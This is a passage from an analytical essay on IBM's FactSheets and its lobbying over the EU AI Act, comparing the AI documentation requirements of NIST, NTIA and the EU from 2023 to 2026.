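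The label mattered because the draft placed fewer obligations on everyone else. On human oversight, for example, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) notes that an organization using a system only had to follow the provider's instructions. If those instructions did not call for rigorous oversight, the organization would not be liable for the lack of it.

### Which companies should owe the facts

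In 2019 IBM's researchers expected companies that build AI services to get facts about the components from their suppliers. Two years later IBM was trying to keep the Act's duties from applying to many of those suppliers. The positions are technically compatible, since the researchers had proposed a voluntary practice and IBM was objecting to legal duties. But a company that builds a high-risk system needs those facts to comply, and may not get them from a supplier with no duty to provide them.

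IBM argued that a company that turns a general tool into a high-risk system should be responsible for compliance, because it decides what the system is for. IBM also expected suppliers to cooperate with their customers, as Recital 60 of the draft envisaged.

The first answer works well for IBM's example, Watson Studio, a workspace where data scientists build models. IBM cannot know whether a customer will use it to rank job applicants or to forecast cement sales. The answer works less well for pre-trained models, which IBM put on the same list. Suppose the maker of the loan-scoring system uses a pre-trained language model to read applicants' letters. The maker can test how the finished system treats different groups, but it has to ask the supplier what text it used to train the model. Under the lab's principle that responsibility should follow control, the supplier should have to provide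 that information. IBM also told the Commission that the original developer might sometimes be the right party to test for bias, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket exemption.

The second answer is weaker still, because recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create binding duties by themselves. IBM wanted the exemption in an article of the Act but was content to leave the cooperation in a recital. The builder of the loan system would then have had a legal duty to document it but no clear right under the Act to the facts it needed. Making the builder responsible for the use and the supplier responsible for facts about the component would have met IBM's main concern without this problem.

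Critics made a similar case against other companies. Schyns describes how Google and Microsoft lobbied in 2022 to keep general-purpose AI out of the rules for high-risk systems, and argues that exempting the companies that make the underlying models "tears a massive hole in the regulation". Schyns reports that the European Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, saw no benefit for its members in a letter against the general-purpose AI proposals. Schyns explains that an exemption would leave smaller companies with the work of complying. Corporate Europe Observatory repeated the criticism in *Byte by byte* (2023), which accuses Big Tech of trying to shift responsibility to "downstream deployers".

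Schyns does not accuse IBM of taking part and mentions the company only as a member of the expert group. IBM is indirectly linked to the letter through BSA, the trade association behind it. Leclerc chaired BSA's policy committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa when the lab launched, more than two years before the letter. It is unknown whether IBM was involved in the letter, but IBM had made much the same request in its own name in 2021, so the criticism applies to it either way.

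### IBM's commercial interest

A second criticism is that IBM favored disclosure because the company would gain from it. Disclosure usually costs a technology company less than a ban or a mandatory outside test, and IBM sells software that helps with documentation.

According to Brody and Carville, IBM's 2020 initiative sought rules that might be stricter than industry would write for itself but less strict than governments might impose alone. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, told them that meeting agreed standards could become a selling point and perhaps lower a company's legal liability. He argued against simply opposing regulation because governments would eventually react to some scandal, and then "you will get more of a prescriptive, top-down regulation". Hagemann gave another business reason in TechTarget's *IBM's Policy Lab calls for AI regulation*, saying that corporate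 customers would be slow to adopt AI they did not trust.

None of this was unique to IBM. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), an analysis of replies to an EU consultation on AI rules, found that technology companies saw lower risks in AI than other businesses did but wanted equally strict legislation. The study suggests that they may have wanted predictable rules. A company's support for regulation can be sincere even if it prefers the least costly rules.

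There is less evidence that software sales motivated IBM's policy positions. IBM announced its commercial FactSheet tools a few months after the transparency post, and Dobrin promoted them as a way for organizations to "streamline their compliance and reporting processes". In its response to the UK competition authority, IBM recommended both the free FactSheets website and Watson OpenScale, a commercial product for monitoring AI models. So IBM sometimes promoted a product while giving policy advice. But a company that sells compliance software has reason to welcome strict documentation rules, because they give its customers more to comply with. A wish to sell software therefore does not explain why IBM tried to soften parts of the AI Act.

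IBM's position as a supplier of general-purpose tools explains that better. If the law puts the duties on companies that build with those tools, IBM avoids the cost, and its customers have a new reason to buy software that helps them comply. This is an inference from what IBM sold and what it asked for, and some evidence counts against a purely commercial reading. IBM gave away the FactSheets method, supported bans on some uses of AI, and told the Commission that it had stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software. In its 2021 submission to NIST, it also backed mandatory bias testing for certain high-risk systems, such as those that police use. But the same list of proposals would have made the owners of high-risk systems, often IBM's customers, responsible for any required impact assessment before deployment.

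## What standards bodies and lawmakers adopted, 2023 to 2026

NIST finished its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, nine months after IBM commented on the draft. NIST's Playbook, an online companion to the framework, cites FactSheets as further reading. Later US and EU texts call for much of the same information without adopting IBM's format. The overlap is weak evidence of IBM's influence, because bank supervisors and product-safety laws required similar records long before IBM proposed FactSheets in 2018.

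### NIST's framework and its Playbook

NIST's voluntary framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, advises developers and deployers to consider adjusting their transparency in proportion to the stakes, and to account for the need to protect proprietary information. IBM had asked for both, but these are common positions. NIST only encourages developers to try different kinds of transparency tools with the organizations that deploy their systems.

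The Playbook is more specific. In *Govern*, the part about internal policies, NIST suggests that organizations document a system's uses, risks, limitations, training data, algorithm and test results, among other things. The reading list for this advice includes the 2019 FactSheets article and the 2021 version of the paper on the seven-step method. *Map*, the part about understanding a system's context, also lists the FactSheets article, along with model cards and datasheets.

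IBM attached an earlier version of the method paper to its 2021 submission to NIST, which may have helped put the paper on the list. But the same list includes the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on the models banks use, which already called for detailed documentation. The *Measure* part of NIST's Playbook recommends datasheets, model cards and data statements (descriptions of language datasets) by name, but doesn't mention FactSheets.

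Even these citations may not last, because NIST is revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards. According to a notice now on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, though that instruction does not concern documentation.

### The 2024 accountability report

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on technology policy, published a report on AI accountability in March 2024. The report's main list of promising documents, in *Standardize and Encourage Information Production* (2024), includes datasheets, model cards, system cards, technical reports and data nutrition labels, but not FactSheets.

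NTIA's list does not include the format IBM's researchers developed, but its report does cite IBM's policy argument. The report recommends that the form and scope of disclosure suit the audience and the level of risk, and a footnote quotes IBM's comment that legislation would need to account for different risks. The same footnote cites Google DeepMind and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group.

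NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) also contains evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure. It compares documents that AI developers chose to publish. Meta's model card for its first LLaMA language model listed the share of training data from each source, including 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. In the LLaMA 2 card, Meta described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size or how it built the training dataset.

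IBM's researchers had expected peer pressure to turn disclosure into a de facto requirement. Publishing some kind of document became common, but Meta told readers less about the second model than about the first. NTIA found that such differences make it hard to compare models, or to tell whether a company is withholding information or doesn't have it.

System cards, which describe how several models work together to perform a task, come closest to IBM's original idea. NTIA quotes Meta's argument that a card for a single model cannot give a full picture of what a system does. In 2018, IBM's researchers had made much the same argument for documenting services. Meta may have reached this view independently, since any company that combines models is likely to notice the problem.

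### NIST's draft standard for public documentation

In March 2025, NIST announced that it would write "zero drafts", preliminary standards that it prepares with public input and then offers to a standards body. AI documentation was one of the first two topics. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026; NIST AI 300-1) set out the first full draft in July 2026.

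The draft has a template with seven main fields for datasets and another with eight for models. The model fields are identity, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Each template requires only the field that identifies the dataset or model, so a company could conform to the basic model template without reporting any test results.

Anyone can write a stricter version of a template, called a profile, for a particular industry or level of risk. A profile can add fields and make optional ones compulsory, but it can't contradict the basic template. Amironesei and Dunietz supply a default profile for each template. The dataset profile requires the provider to describe what the data contains and, if the dataset has an intended task, how the provider checked that it suits that task. The model profile is looser. It recommends but doesn't require test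 results and references to the training data, and it leaves results for different groups and resistance to attacks optional.

Profiles are a sensible way to make documentation easier to compare, a problem IBM's researchers never solved after they let each organization write its own template. Under NIST's scheme, suppliers to hospitals and banks could add different details under the same main headings. How well readers can compare the results will depend on whether each industry settles on a demanding profile.

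Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that more detail helps a reader judge a model but can also expose personal data, help attackers, overwhelm ordinary readers and go out of date sooner. The draft leaves each organization to balance these effects according to its own objectives, and advises keeping proprietary information out of public documents.

The original FactSheet was more useful to readers when a company kept information secret, because the answer "Proprietary" at least showed that something was missing. Under NIST's basic template, a company can drop an optional field, and readers can't tell whether it is hiding the answer or never had one. In the default profile for models, NIST reduces this problem a little by asking companies that can't disclose a dataset to describe the characteristics readers are likely to need.

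The draft's advice on process resembles the advice in IBM's studies. It tells organizations to record facts throughout development, share the work among the people who know those facts, and ask readers what they need. The draft does not credit FactSheets, but its bibliography is still blank, so the final version may cite them.

The July draft is also less demanding than the plan that preceded it. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed that organizations fill in every field in each template, though NIST asked reviewers how strict to be. BSA (2025), the software trade association, asked for tiered disclosure and better protection of proprietary information. The draft is closer to what BSA requested, but NIST does not attribute the change to BSA, and it is unclear whether IBM commented.

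Comments closed on September 16, 2026. NIST plans to revise the document again, possibly for the last time. It will then submit it to the US committee that takes part in international AI standards work under ISO and IEC, two global standards organizations. That committee would have to propose it as a project, and its international counterpart would have to accept it. Any resulting standard would be voluntary.

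### The dispute over whole systems

NIST first considered covering AI systems as well as datasets and models. It dropped systems in the 2025 outline, despite what it called "substantial interest", because researchers had studied system documentation less and organizations had less practice with it. Amironesei and Dunietz kept the narrower scope and wrote that they had found no principled way to include some parts of a system, such as a filter that checks a model's output, and leave out others.

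CDT objected to the outline. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports the group's argument that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact. CDT pointed to several existing research frameworks for documenting systems and asked NIST to make clear that it would return to the subject. The July draft leaves systems to "future work" without setting a date.

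CDT's argument is essentially the one IBM originally made for documenting services. NIST counts only a model's architecture and learned parameters as the model. In the loan example, a document about the scoring model could therefore be complete by NIST's definition without mentioning the bank's cutoff of 600 points, even though moving the cutoff would change how many creditworthy self-employed people the bank turns away.

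Still, NIST has a point about maturity, since even IBM's researchers did not arrive at a common template. CDT is right that proposals exist, but a standard needs evidence that different organizations can use the same one. A few system-level fields, such as the components, the decision thresholds and any tests of the whole system, might have been a reasonable compromise.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

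The EU went much further than the US. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes documentation compulsory. A provider of a high-risk system must prepare a technical file before selling the system and keep the file up to date. The file covers the system's purpose, design, training data, test results, known limits, security measures and human oversight. The provider must keep it for ten years and show it to regulators who ask. The Act says the description of training data should take the form of "datasheets" where relevant, but it does not mention FactSheets.

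The customer gets separate instructions for use, which are closer to a FactSheet. They must state the system's accuracy, its limits, the circumstances that could make it unsafe and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. IBM Policy Lab's 2020 proposal had not specified what a supplier must tell a bank. The bank must tell the gardener that it uses a high-risk system. If the decision has a significant effect, the gardener can also demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

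The provider must also sign an EU declaration of conformity, a supplier's declaration of the kind that gave FactSheets their original name. The declaration identifies the system and the provider, states that the system complies with the Act, and lists any standards the provider relied on. For most high-risk uses, including credit scoring and recruitment, the provider checks its own compliance, with no outside body required.

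The AI Act resembles IBM's proposal because both borrow from an older tradition of product declarations. EU product law has long required manufacturers of goods such as toys and machinery to keep a technical file and sign a declaration before they attach the CE mark. A 2008 EU decision set out a model declaration for use across product laws, and the AI Act follows the same pattern.

The AI Act also lacked agreed standards, because European standards bodies were late in writing them. Largely for this reason, lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 to postpone its rules for high-risk AI, most of which would have applied from August 2026. These rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as lending and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

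IBM got some of the changes it had requested in 2021. Data must now be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", and the person overseeing a system must be able to "properly" understand it, rather than "fully", as in the draft. Regulators can still demand source code, but only when they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Many others had also criticized the draft's wording, so IBM can't take sole credit for the changes.

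IBM largely lost on its most far-reaching request, since the final Act has no blanket exemption for suppliers of components and pre-trained models. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help it will give, unless it offers the component under a free and open-source license. This exception does not cover general-purpose models. The builder of the loan system now has a legal basis for asking its suppliers for facts.

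### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act also sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. These duties were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

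A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It includes a Model Documentation Form, which marks whether each item may be seen by the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Hind and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that software could select facts for each type of reader from a shared record. The form similarly sorts facts by reader, though nothing in it indicates that the idea came from IBM.

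The table compares these documents with a FactSheet. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models, whose providers have extra duties.

| | FactSheet | EU: high-risk system | EU: general-purpose model | NIST draft: model, default profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader | Customers | Regulators for the technical file; deployers for the instructions | Regulators and companies building on the model | The public |
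| Purpose | Asked | Required | Required | Recommended |
| Test results | Asked, by group where relevant | Required, by group where relevant | Required only for systemic-risk models | Recommended; by group optional |
| Security against attacks | Asked | Required | Required only for systemic-risk models | Optional |
| Origin of training data | Asked | Required where relevant | Required | Recommended |
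| Earlier versions | Supplier keeps old results | Provider keeps the file for ten years | Code signatories keep old versions for ten years | Organization decides |
| Can the supplier decline to answer? | Yes | No | No, for required items | Yes, for most fields |

The high-risk rules cover nearly everything in a FactSheet and leave the supplier less room to avoid a question, but the public can't see the technical file. A company building on an ordinary general-purpose model is entitled to learn the type and origin of the training data but not how often the model makes mistakes, although a FactSheet would have included questions about both.

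### IBM's positions since 2023

IBM kept its main argument as attention turned to large language models. In its 2023 guide to foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build products on, IBM urged policymakers to promote transparency and to keep basing rules on the risk of each use. In May 2023, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told a US Senate subcommittee that the riskiest uses should face the strictest rules, that companies should tell people when they are interacting with AI, and that high-risk systems should undergo impact assessments.

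Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed at the same hearing that a new agency license the most powerful models. Montgomery preferred to rely on existing regulators, and IBM explicitly opposed licensing that September. IBM had a commercial reason to oppose it, since the company releases many of its models openly and licensing could have made that harder. But its position was also consistent with the precision regulation it had advocated since 2020.

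In 2025, IBM signed the EU's Code of Practice, committing to document its own general-purpose models and to give information to the companies that build on them. Four years earlier, it had asked the Commission not to treat suppliers of pre-trained models as providers. Signing was voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act's underlying duties apply to companies whether they sign or not.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and how people use the models. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, the highest of any company, while the average was about 40. Because the index rewards disclosure, a company can score well by publishing unflattering results, and a high score does not mean that a model is safe or accurate.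 The index also provides little information about whether IBM's customers disclose anything about the systems they build with its models.
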